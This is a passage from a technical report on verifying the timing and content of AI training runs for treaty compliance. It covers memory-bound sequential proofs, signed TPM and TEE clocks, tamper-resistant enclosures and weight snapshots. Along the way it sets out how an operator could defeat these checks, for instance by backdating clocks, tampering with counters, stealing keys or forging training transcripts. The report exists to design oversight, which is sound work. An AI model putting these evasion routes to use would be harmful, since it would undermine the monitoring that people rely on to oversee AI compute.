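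*Witnessd* (2026) combines the two methods by putting about a million squarings between checkpoints and anchoring the result in Bitcoin and with a timestamp authority. Those squarings would take 1.4 seconds on Fabrot's processor and 0.07 seconds on Cryptophage's FPGA, so almost all the evidence about dates comes from the anchors. Anyone who disputes a date has to allege that the miners colluded or that somebody compromised the authority.

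### Functions limited by memory latency

Fetching data from memory is harder to speed up than arithmetic. According to figures Condrey cites, the delay before ordinary memory delivers a requested item fell by a factor of only 1.3 in two decades, while the data it can deliver per second grew twentyfold. In April 2026 Condrey proposed PoSME (proof of sequential memory execution), a function that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

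The prover first fills one gibibyte of memory with about 17 million blocks derived from a starting value. Each step then works as follows:

1. The prover hashes the current state to get the address of a block, and reads that block.
2. It hashes the block's content into the state, which gives the address of the next block. It does this for eight blocks in a row.
3. It uses the result to choose another block and overwrites it with a value that depends on everything it has just read.
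4. It adds the outcome to a running hash, from which the next step begins.

The processor can't fetch a block early because the address isn't known in advance. Each read takes 40 to 50 nanoseconds on current DDR5 memory and each hash takes about 3 nanoseconds, so faster arithmetic saves little time. The constant overwriting also discourages provers from storing less than the full gibibyte. Condrey estimates that a prover that stored no blocks would have to do ten times the work.

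To check a run, the verifier samples 128 steps, along with the earlier steps that wrote the data the sampled steps read. Sampling is safer here than for a plain hash chain, because invented memory contents should cause errors in many later steps. The proofs are about 8 to 64 megabytes, depending on how far back the verifier checks.

AI chips are slow at this work. In Condrey's tests, four Nvidia graphics processors, including an H100, took 14 to 19 times as long as the ordinary processor in the same machine. Condrey estimates that a custom chip would be only about 1.3 times as fast as a consumer computer. For Argon2id, a password-protection function that uses a lot of memory, a custom chip is 8 to 16 times as fast.

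The figure of 1.3 compares two types of memory, DDR5 and the HBM3 used with AI chips. Nobody has built the custom chip, so nobody has measured its speed. Condrey's own comparison table lists the advantage as about 2. Condrey also gives 20 nanoseconds as the physical minimum for a random read from HBM3, which would make it 2 to 2.5 times as fast as DDR5.

The ratio also depends on the honest prover's computer. If a custom chip were 1.3 times as fast as the best of the 17 platforms, it would be 3 times as fast as the slowest. A chain that took the slowest platform 90 days would then prove only that at least 30 days had passed, because the custom chip could compute it in that time.

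New kinds of memory could widen the speed gap between provers. Condrey mentions designs that put processors inside the memory and could cut a read from about 50 nanoseconds to 10. The first state to build such memory would be about four times as fast as everyone else, if each hash adds 3 nanoseconds to the read. If every prover had it, the limit would change but the gap would not widen. A chip with a gibibyte of fast memory next to its processor might give a similar advantage.

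### Whether cost would deter a state

Condrey argues that building a custom chip to gain a 30% lead over a $500 laptop would be irrational in most attacks. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, study this kind of argument for blockchains, where an attacker might profit by learning a random value early. Suppose the reward is *V*, the honest calculation takes *t* seconds and the attacker's machine costs *c* per second, including a share of its purchase price. In the simplest case, the attacker's profit is

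V − ct/α

A delay deters the attacker only if the attack would not be profitable. Shang and Chen find that many proposed blockchain delays of a few seconds fail this test under plausible conditions.

A state that wants to hide a training run stands to gain much more. Suppose it pays €75 million for a chip, roughly the price of a 5-nanometre production run, and spreads the cost over a year. With a speed ratio of 1.3, forging a 90-day history takes 69 days and accounts for about €14 million of that cost, excluding electricity and design work. That expense would hardly deter a state that valued the hidden run at €1 billion. A state might also act for military reasons without calculating a profit, in which case Shang and Chen's definition of security doesn't apply.

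Against such an adversary, the verifier has to rely on the speed ratio. A true ratio of 1.3 would be a large improvement over 10 or 20, since the forger would have to start preparing more than two months ahead. It would still not settle the treaty dispute, because the operator's 70-day chain had to prove that more than 60 days had passed, and with a ratio of 1.3 it proves only 54.

Condrey accepts that PoSME proves steps, not elapsed time, and suggests adding a VDF, signed times from a trusted execution environment, or regular beacon values. A VDF would not solve the problem, because it also needs a rate bound, though probably a looser one.

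### Location checks and the speed of light

Location checks for AI chips also rely on timing, but their bound comes from the speed of light. A trusted server sends a nonce to a chip, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal travels both ways, so a reply after *t* milliseconds shows that the signing device is at most 150*t* kilometres away. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the device is within 300 kilometres.

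A verifier that estimates a chip's distance from its response time doesn't need a bound on how fast the chip computes. It can count the chip's signing time as travel time, which makes the estimate less precise but can't make the chip look closer than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, but they often take indirect routes and meet congestion, and these delays also make the chip look farther away. A response-time limit that is too tight will therefore raise false alarms about honest chips.

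The speed of light sets too loose a limit on repeated squaring to be useful. Light crosses a circuit 5 millimetres wide in about 17 picoseconds, and Cryptophage's FPGA took 4,000 times as long for each squaring. A verifier who allowed for every speed-up within this limit would learn almost nothing from a 90-day chain about how much time had passed.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation as ways of locating exported chips. Tavenner interviewed one of the researchers for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). Only physical inspections and timed signals met all the researchers' criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per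 dollar than timed signals.

CSET still sees serious limitations in the method. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, so it can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also can't show who is using a chip. A reply shows that the signing device was within a certain area at one moment, but doesn't show what the chip was computing.

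Nvidia plans to make location checks compulsory for some customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia gave no start date. According to Voltgrid News, only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can produce the signed reports the tool relies on, so the older H100s in the treaty dispute could not provide them.

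The distance limit applies to whatever device holds the signing key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A decoy near the server could then answer in place of a chip on another continent and still pass the distance check. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their method recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy.

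## Signed clocks inside tamper-resistant hardware

A sealed device with its own clock needs no rate bound. It can also date events when it cannot reach a witness, for instance in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. But the verifier has to trust the device's key, software, clock and manufacturer, even though the device is in a building that the prover controls.

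### How a device signs a date

A dated statement is an attestation that also covers a clock reading and a record. Suppose the operator in the treaty dispute had a guarantee processor beside each H100. When the verifier sends a nonce *n*, the processor signs it together with the firmware hash *m*, the clock reading *t* and the hash *h* of the record:

   s = Sign(n, m, t, h)

Each time the hardware starts, a small program that nobody can change calculates *m* before the firmware runs and stores the result where the firmware can't alter it. The verifier compares *m* with the hash of firmware it has audited.

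One signature has to cover all four values, or the operator could attach an old clock reading to a new record. The firmware hash matters because different firmware could replace *t* with any date.

In a live exchange, the clock reading adds little. The processor must have signed after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived, and the verifier can time both on its own clock. A sealed clock is useful between such exchanges. If the data centre is offline for six weeks, the processor can timestamp each log entry as the chip writes it, and the verifier can check afterwards whether the clock is still right.

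Many servers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that signs its clock readings. According to *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the specification from TCG, the industry body behind the TPM, every attestation begins with a fixed marker and includes the name of the signing key, the caller's nonce, the clock values and the TPM's firmware version. The TPM will not use a key reserved for attestations to sign outside data that begins with this marker, so the owner can't write a false attestation and have the TPM sign it.

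### From powered-on time to calendar dates

A TPM does not track the calendar date. Its signed time statement contains the milliseconds since the last start, a longer-running clock, and counts of resets and restarts, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_gettime*. The longer-running clock measures how long the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it, according to tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock*. An example in Linux Plumbers Conference's *A Ridiculiously Short Intro into Device Attestation* shows 44 hours and 57 minutes since the last start, 57 days and nearly 9 hours on the longer-running clock, and 17 power cycles. Because that clock does not count time without power, the 57 days could have accumulated over two months or five years.

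A verifier can turn such readings into dates by asking for two of them. Suppose the clock shows *c*₁ at calendar time *t*₁ and *c*₂ at *t*₂. A record that the TPM signed in between, at clock value *c*, then has a calendar time *t* within these limits:

t₁ + (c − c₁) ≤ t ≤ t₂ − (c₂ − c)

The gap between the limits equals the total time the TPM was off. For example, suppose a verifier reads the clock at noon on 1 March and noon on 31 March, and it has advanced by only 27 days. The TPM was off for the other three. If a record's clock value is ten days above the first reading, the TPM signed the record between noon on 11 March and noon on 14 March. The reset count can narrow this range. If the count in the record is the same as on 1 March, the TPM had not yet been off, and the date is 11 March. If it is the same as on 31 March, every outage came before the record was signed, and the date is 14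 March.

This calculation assumes that the owner has not adjusted the clock. Reference code from TCG (2014) rejects attempts to set a TPM's clock back, but the owner can set it forward. After a secret three-day shutdown, the owner could advance the clock by three days, and the two readings would match the calendar again. The reset count would still show that the TPM had restarted, but not how long it had been off.

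The owner may also be able to change the clock's speed. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a misconfigured TPM can run up to 32.5% fast or slow. An owner could run the clock slow for the first half of March and fast for the second. The verifier would see correct readings at the start and end of the month, but a record from the middle would appear nearly five days too old. If the speed can be wrong by a fraction *δ* and the verifier takes a reading every *L* hours, a date can be wrong by up to *δL*/2 hours. With a 32.5% speed error and hourly readings, that is just under ten minutes.

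### Four sources of time

| Source | What a signed reading proves | How the owner could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time clock | The calendar time, if somebody set the clock correctly and it has run undisturbed since | Reset it, cut off its battery, or heat or cool it to change its speed |
| Cycle counter | How long the chip has been running | Switch the chip off, or change the counter's speed or starting value |
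| Monotonic counter | The order of signed statements, and whether any are missing | Wait as long as it likes between statements, or produce many at once |
| Network time | That the time stated by the server had already passed | Delay or block the server's replies |

A real-time clock is the only one of these that can date an event without outside help, but even an undisturbed clock drifts. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), reports that cheap quartz crystals can gain or lose several minutes a day, while crystals in a temperature-controlled oven are off by only a few seconds. At two minutes a day, a clock left uncorrected for 90 days is off by three hours, nearly half the time the operator would need to use up its treaty allowance for further training. At three seconds a day, the error is four and a half minutes.

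A cycle counter can't show that a chip was off. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), the design with the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up running time under a limit measured in cycles. They suggest usage reports as a possible remedy. A log dated by cycles has the same weakness, because two consecutive entries may be a second or a month apart.

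A monotonic counter goes up by one with each signed statement and never goes down, so it exposes missing statements just as numbered submissions to a log do. The counter doesn't record the time, so it works best alongside one of the other sources.

Network time comes from a server whose replies the device can authenticate. The device notes the time *T*₁ when it sends a request and the time *T*₄ when the reply arrives, both on its own clock. The server adds the time *T*₂ when it received the request and the time *T*₃ when it answered. The device then estimates how far its clock is behind:

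θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

Suppose the clock is right, the request takes *a* seconds and the reply takes *b* seconds. The formula then gives (*a* − *b*)/2, which is zero only if both directions are equally slow. If the owner, who controls the building's network, holds back the reply for ten minutes, the device sets its clock back about five minutes, and its next records look about five minutes older than they are.

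The device can limit this by rejecting slow replies. If it accepts only replies that arrive within two seconds, the error is at most one second. But to measure the two seconds, it needs a counter that the owner can't slow down. Without one, a signed reply gives only an earliest date, like a beacon value. An operator could then make a training run appear to have ended before the treaty took effect by withholding the later replies.

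### Why a protected program needs a protected clock

A TEE keeps the machine's operating system from reading or changing the program inside it. But in many designs, the program still gets the time from the host, the machine that runs the TEE. With the first generation of Intel's SGX, a TEE for individual programs, the program had to get the value of the processor's cycle counter from untrusted software. The second generation lets the program read the counter directly, but according to Bettinger and colleagues, the operating system can still interrupt the program and change the counter's value before the program resumes.

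This lets an operator backdate a record almost as easily as if there were no TEE. The operator sets the host's clock to 3 February, and the protected program runs as intended and signs a statement with that date. The firmware hash, nonce and signature all pass the verifier's checks.

Some designs compare the time from several sources. T3E, which Bettinger and colleagues describe, uses a TPM as its clock. A verified reading can take hundreds of milliseconds, so T3E uses each reading several times and pauses the program when the reading reaches a fixed limit of uses. An attacker who delays the readings therefore slows the program, which a client may notice. The right limit is hard to choose because programs need the time at different rates.

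*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) uses a group of protected clock programs on different machines. After an interruption, a program gets the time from a peer, or from an outside time server if no peer can help. Later work found a serious flaw in how the programs always adopt the fastest clock in the group, which lets an attacker who speeds up the clock on one machine push the clocks on uncompromised machines arbitrarily far into the future.

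TriHaRd, the replacement that Bettinger and colleagues propose, uses the peers only to check a clock, not to set it. Each program first measures its cycle counter against a time server over a long period, such as 100 seconds. It then contacts the server about once a minute and makes small corrections. With 64 seconds between contacts and a permitted drift of 15 microseconds per second, the two clocks may differ by at most 960 microseconds. Between contacts, the program compares the counter with the number of simple instructions the processor completes. Any interruption makes the clock suspect, so the program issues no timestamps until enough peers confirm its time.

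This works if the attacker controls at most *f* of 2*f* + 1 machines. A cloud customer who fears a few compromised servers may find that assumption reasonable. In the treaty dispute, however, the operator controls every machine in the data centre, so all the peers could run on hosts with the same false time. At least half of the peers would have to be elsewhere, controlled by parties the verifier trusts, and they would then serve much the same purpose as witnesses.

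Newer TEEs that protect a whole virtual machine guard the counter better. Intel's TDX detects when the host's software has shifted the counter and raises an error, and AMD's SecureTSC gives each virtual machine a counter that the host can't alter. But the starting date must still come from outside. These TEEs also require the verifier to trust more code.

Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, note that no commercial TEE supports protected software throughout its life with features such as secure timekeeping. Their toolkit, Keyfort, uses only about 50 lines of code in the most privileged firmware to add a trusted clock to TEEs based on the open RISC-V processor design. The code is short because Keyfort assumes that this firmware and the hardware beneath it are uncompromised.

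*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100s like those in the dispute have no sealed log, and that whoever controls the host can reset, forge or suppress their usage counters.

### Sealing the key and the clock

The physical defences differ in what they do after somebody breaks in. A tamper-evident seal only shows the damage at the next inspection. If inspectors find the seal intact in March and broken in June, they have to distrust every clock reading since March. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that attackers can defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Cameras would make it even harder to do this undetected.

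A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of conductors in its walls, that detect a breach and immediately trigger the erasure of the keys. The enclosure may also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider ways to do this, such as a surge from charged capacitors, thousands of tiny fuse-like elements built into the chip, and a thin layer of material that burns through it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the detection system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

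A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny irregularities in a piece of hardware, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Damaging the mesh changes those properties, so the key is lost. A PUF needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. A PUF also doesn't keep time, so a device that combined one with a real-time clock would still need a battery for the clock.

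Security modules for banks and governments have combined such defences for decades. The US standard for certifying them is FIPS 140, whose highest rating is level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with that rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. A data centre could use one module to keep the time and sign the hourly root of its log, without waiting for new AI chips. The module would date the chips' reports but would not check whether they were true.

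The flexHEG design would put similar protection around the AI chips themselves. A memo that preceded it, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), calls for a real-time clock inside the tamper detection and a power source independent of the building's supply. It also suggests a circuit that destroys the chip if its power fails, so that an attacker gains nothing by draining the battery. However, an honest owner would also lose the chip if its battery ran flat in storage. A milder rule would mark the clock as unset after a power failure and prevent it from signing dates until a verifier had set it again.

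Heat makes AI chips harder to enclose than banks' security modules. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall, and every opening helps an attacker. A larger enclosure around a whole tray or rack is easier to build, but technicians have to open it more often. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times. Hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If every repair erases a key, the affected chips' signed logs stop and restart under new keys, and an operator could pass off tampering as maintenance. Spare chips inside each enclosure would reduce the number of repairs.

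AMD has announced new Versal chips that protect the back of the silicon, a weak point of ordinary chips. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, reports that a second piece of silicon full of sensors is bonded over the entire back of the main one. If somebody tampers with this layer or removes it, the chip won't start. AMD is aiming the chips at customers in defence, infrastructure, data centre networking and finance. It expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

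The Versal devices perform up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's rate, so they wouldn't replace the chips that train large models. Their programmable logic makes them closer to what a guarantee processor needs. Petrie and Aarne recommend such logic because outsiders can audit its configuration. The announced protections cover keys, startup and electrical interference, so a buyer who wanted signed dates would have to examine the clock separately.

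Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG parts would displace other chips in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. They think a tamper-evident enclosure for existing chips could be ready in one to three years.

### What attackers have obtained

Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs on sale today. Monfared and colleagues list several practical attacks on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV, and report that others have broken the H100's confidential computing mode, Nvidia's version of a TEE, at low cost. They also report that Nvidia's documentation for the mode excludes protection against advanced physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from outward signs such as timing or power use. That exclusion makes sense for a customer who rents chips from a reputable cloud company and worries about its other tenants, but in a treaty dispute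 the suspect owns the building and can open the servers.

Software flaws alone can compromise a signed clock, because many flaws in trusted execution environment (TEE) software let an attacker change the code inside the TEE, including the clock's. Nasrullah and Anwar count 50 vulnerabilities that researchers found between 2018 and 2023 in OP-TEE, a TEE system for Arm processors, and rate seven of them critical. A compromised clock is worse than an ordinary one, because the verifier trusts it and has stopped looking for other evidence.

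Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack that recovered a secret from the permanent memory of a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, after the maker had already revised the chip in response to earlier findings. The attack required physical access, destructive preparation of the chip and about $250,000 of laboratory equipment. This figure is only a rough guide to the cost of attacking a server processor or a level 4 module, because a microcontroller is a much simpler target. It is still a tiny fraction of what a state might spend on a secret training run.

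The number of devices an attacker has to break depends on the design. If each of the 10,000 chips signs its own log, an attacker needs all 10,000 keys to forge the whole cluster's record. A laboratory that broke one chip a day would need 27 years. If the chips instead send unsigned logs to a single module that adds the date, the attacker needs only that module's key. A software flaw that can be exploited on every chip removes the advantage of separate keys. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that the cost per device is hard to estimate. They want that cost to exceed what most attackers would gain.

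### Signing for the past with a stolen key

A stolen signing key puts old statements in doubt as well as new ones. Suppose the operator extracts a chip's key on 1 June. It can then write a false log entry showing that the chip was idle on 3 February, add a clock reading from that day and sign it. The signature will pass the same check as a genuine one from February. Once the verifier learns of the theft, it can't rely on any date supported by this key alone, including the accurate ones.

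Records that the operator had anchored with a witness before 1 June still have reliable dates. Knowing when the theft could have happened also helps. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently signal that all is well, and that somebody investigate any chip that stops signalling. If extracting a key means taking the chip out of service, the theft can't have happened before the last signal, so statements that the verifier had received by then can't have been forged with the stolen key.

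Without a witness, the device can protect its past by erasing old keys. One way to do this is to give it a new secret every day, which it calculates by hashing the secret of the day before:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

The device derives each day's signing key from that day's secret and erases both at midnight, keeping only the next secret. A thief who opens it on 1 June can calculate the keys for 2 June and every later day. To sign for 31 May, the thief would have to reverse the hash function.

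The verifier needs to know which public key belongs to which day, and the list has to be final before the device goes into use. Otherwise a thief who found a long-lived master key could certify a second set of keys for February. During manufacture, the device can calculate ten years of daily public keys, 3,650 in all, and combine them in a Merkle tree whose root the manufacturer certifies. The proof that a key belongs to 3 February is then 12 hashes long, or 384 bytes.

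The scheme fails if somebody copied the first secret before the device left the factory, because every later key is derived from it. It also depends on the clock it is meant to support. If the owner can stop the clock on 3 February, the clock never reaches midnight and that day's key stays in the device. A verifier who asks for a fresh statement every week would find the device still using an old key. To avoid detection, the owner would have to restart the clock and bring it up to date before each request, and so could backdate a record by at most a week.

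### Chips made by a rival

All these checks rely on the manufacturer's certificate. A manufacturer could keep copies of its chips' secrets, or certify the public key of a program that signs whatever its user wants, rather than that of a real chip. If an American company presents signed dates from American chips, China has to consider that Washington may have ordered the manufacturer to help forge them, because the signatures would be valid either way.

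An operator may also suspect that a foreign guarantee processor contains a hidden means of spying on its work or shutting down its chips. Petrie and Aarne expect states to help design a system meant to check them, which would give them chances to plant subtle weaknesses. A state might, for example, make the enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser. Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage that introduces small, unpredictable errors into a rival's AI work, and compare it to Stuxnet, a computer worm.

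Their first remedy is an open design. If anyone can read the plans and the firmware, experts from both states can look for weaknesses before production starts. The finished chips may still differ from the plans, so inspectors would pick chips at random and compare scans of them with the published design. If 1% of the 10,000 processors contain a hidden change, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten do, the chance falls to 26%. Random inspection therefore suits designs in which a cheat has to alter many chips, but if the whole data centre takes its time from one module, inspectors have to examine that module.

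Monitors also need to check the keys. Petrie and Aarne propose that each production monitor publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that third parties can compare the tables. A key that appears only in the manufacturer's table would expose an invented chip. The comparison doesn't reveal whether the manufacturer copied a real chip's secret. Detecting that depends on what the monitors could see while the chip generated the secret.

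Another remedy is to put processors from several manufacturers in each enclosure and have them check one another. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three and deciding what to do by majority vote. For dates, the verifier could take the middle of three signed clock readings. One dishonest clock can't move the middle reading outside the range of the two honest ones, but two can set it to any date.

The voting rule involves the same trade-off as in a consortium of witnesses. If processors from the United States, China and a third country all have to sign, either state can leave an honest operator without proof by refusing to sign. If two signatures are enough, a single refusal does not block the proof, but the two states depend on the third country's manufacturer siding with neither. Petrie and Aarne add that every extra processor is another component that somebody could use to sabotage the chip.

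The manufacturers also have to be independent in practice. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips now in use, and a single company, TSMC, produces them. If TSMC also produced all three guarantee processors, a state with enough influence over its factories could compromise every vote.

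## Tying a dated log to the computing that took place

Even a correctly dated log can be false. To check the log, the verifier needs evidence that only the real computing could have produced, such as the model's weights, or evidence that the operator can't edit, such as an outside measurement of the chips' electric current.

### Snapshots of the weights

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so a training cluster divides the weights into shards and puts one shard on each chip. The chips update their shards after every training step, which means that each chip always holds a recent result of the run. The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023 uses this as follows:

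1. At random moments, the chip's firmware freezes the chip briefly and copies its shard to storage that the operator controls.
2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it sends the hash, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges it.
3. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights.
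4. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the operator supplies the matching shard and the transcript of the run that produced it.
6. The verifier repeats parts of the run to test the transcript, then checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

Snapshots have to be taken at random moments because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocent weights just before each one. The server can also date a snapshot by recording when its hash arrives. A hash that stays on the chip has no outside date, so the firmware would have to add a beacon value and a reading from a sealed clock.

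Inspectors can check only a small share of the chips because a single incriminating snapshot is enough to show a violation. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^24 FLOP. Shavit's guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from the first 10^24 FLOP doesn't show a violation. Doing the second 10^24 FLOP within 30 days takes at least 386 H100s running at their full rate. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains throughout those 30 days has a 95% chance of holding an incriminating hash. If the 386 chips are in a cluster of 10,000, a chip picked at random has a 3.7% chance of holding such a hash, and inspecting 62 random chips has a 90% chance of finding at least one.

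Shavit also estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Dating the end of a run takes more snapshots than detecting the run. Together, the 10,000 chips in the dispute would take about 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every 86 seconds, so a complete set would date the end of the run to within a few minutes. The 62 inspected chips would take only one every four hours. If the operator trained for seven extra hours, enough to use up its allowance, there is a 16% chance that those 62 chips would have no snapshot from that period. The verifier should therefore have every chip send its hashes to the server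 and use inspections to check that the hashes are genuine.

The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests logging the compiled program as well, so that the verifier can later work out where the program stored the weights. Telling training apart from the other work that AI chips do, such as climate modelling, is harder, and there is no simple way to do it. Until there is, some chips would need an exemption, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor.

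### Checking a training transcript

Shavit adapts proof of learning, a method for showing who trained a model, so that a verifier can check a training run by repeating only parts of it. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. Repeating every run in full would take as much computing as all the developers it oversees use.

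Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, give a rule for this comparison. If Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the two reported checkpoints and Ŵᵢ is the verifier's own result, the error is

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

where the double bars measure the distance between two sets of weights. The denominator is the distance the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the two versions. If they moved 100 units and the verifier ended up 2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance *ε*.

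Spot checks like this can miss a short forgery. The run in the treaty dispute takes about 278 hours, so hourly checkpoints would divide it into about 278 segments. If the verifier repeats ten of them at random, it redoes 3.6% of the computing. It then has a 65% chance of finding at least one false segment if a tenth of the segments are false, but only a 22% chance if seven segments are false.

Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment. A model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. The verifier measures the advantage by subtracting the model's error on that text from its average error on held-out text, which the operator did not use for training. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia family of small language models, this score was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately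 after the model had trained on the text, a pattern that a made-up checkpoint would lack.

The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the reported data the operator skipped. The verifier calculates how much each held-out text's score rose between two checkpoints and finds the value that the lowest tenth of these increases fall below. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below that value. If 3% of all the reported texts fall below it, the operator skipped at most about 30% of them. The test needs only a small sample of the data. Choi and colleagues report that their methods can add as little as 1.3% to the computing used in the original run.

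A transcript can pass these tests and still be false if the operator chose a convenient starting point. For example, the operator could report one long run as many short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random generator produces from a short seed. Choi and colleagues derive the seed from the training data and also use it to set the order of the data. A forger then can't design data that steers the weights towards a chosen result, because changing the data changes both the starting weights and the order. Adding a beacon value to the seed would also show that the run started after that value was published.

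This rule is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist when the run begins. Shavit calls this an open problem for any scheme that commits to the data in advance. Nobody has proved either set of checks secure against every forgery, and an operator hiding a banned run might spend more on a false transcript than on the run itself. Shavit sees one advantage for verifiers in being able to keep some of their tests secret until the operator has committed to a transcript.

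Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data and weights. Shavit expects operators to refuse this access, and proposes a cluster with no outside connection that both sides trust. The operator would first hand over only hashes, then later load the data into the cluster. The verifier would learn only whether the checks succeeded.

### Rounding differences between chips

Repeating a calculation on another chip rarely gives exactly the same weights. AI chips keep only a few significant digits and round as they go, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, with three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

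Neural network computations consist largely of sums of thousands of products. A chip splits each sum among many circuits and combines the partial results in an order that depends on its design and software. Chips also differ in how precisely they keep partial results, and in whether they round once or twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third. Two chips can therefore disagree in the last digits, even if they are different models from the same maker. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so small differences grow. According to Shavit, even two repetitions of the same run gradually diverge.

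The tolerance *ε* must cover these differences. If it is too small, the verifier will reject honest transcripts from unfamiliar chips, and if it is too large, a forger can hide false segments within it. The problem is worst between rival states, since export controls may prevent the verifier from buying the chips the operator used.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists what the operator should record so that a verifier can reproduce its arithmetic exactly:

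- the chip model
- the exact weights, in the number format that the chips used
- how the operator divided the work among chips
- the versions of all software, including custom code
- the batch size, which is the number of inputs that the chip processes together

When a finished model is answering requests, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the running log needs just one extra number for each pass through the model.

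A verifier with this information can repeat the work on the same chip model, even if it doesn't trust the chip. It gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed result, so that a rigged chip can't copy the answer, and then compares the two results on a small computer of its own. If the verifier can't get that chip, it can imitate the chip's rounding in software on ordinary processors, as Cankaya has done for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. This is slower, and the verifier needs an accurate description of the arithmetic in every type of chip the operator uses.

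Operators can also fix the order of operations from the start. Cankaya describes a system called Verde that does this with 32-bit numbers and gets identical results on several Nvidia chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that gives the same result whatever the batch size, apparently with little loss of speed. Most of this work concerns running finished models. Training also adds up results across thousands of chips, and those sums need a fixed order too.

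Rounding errors can also serve as evidence. They follow a stable pattern for each chip model, so a verifier can tell if an operator who reports using H100s used something else. But all H100s share the same pattern, so the verifier can't use it to tell whether the work ran in the declared cluster or on H100s elsewhere.

### Timing how a chip answers puzzles

Snapshots depend on firmware that the operator might replace. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues tested whether a verifier can tell how busy a chip is without trusting the chip or the computer it is attached to. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the log lists the chip as idle but the answer comes late, another computation may be using it.

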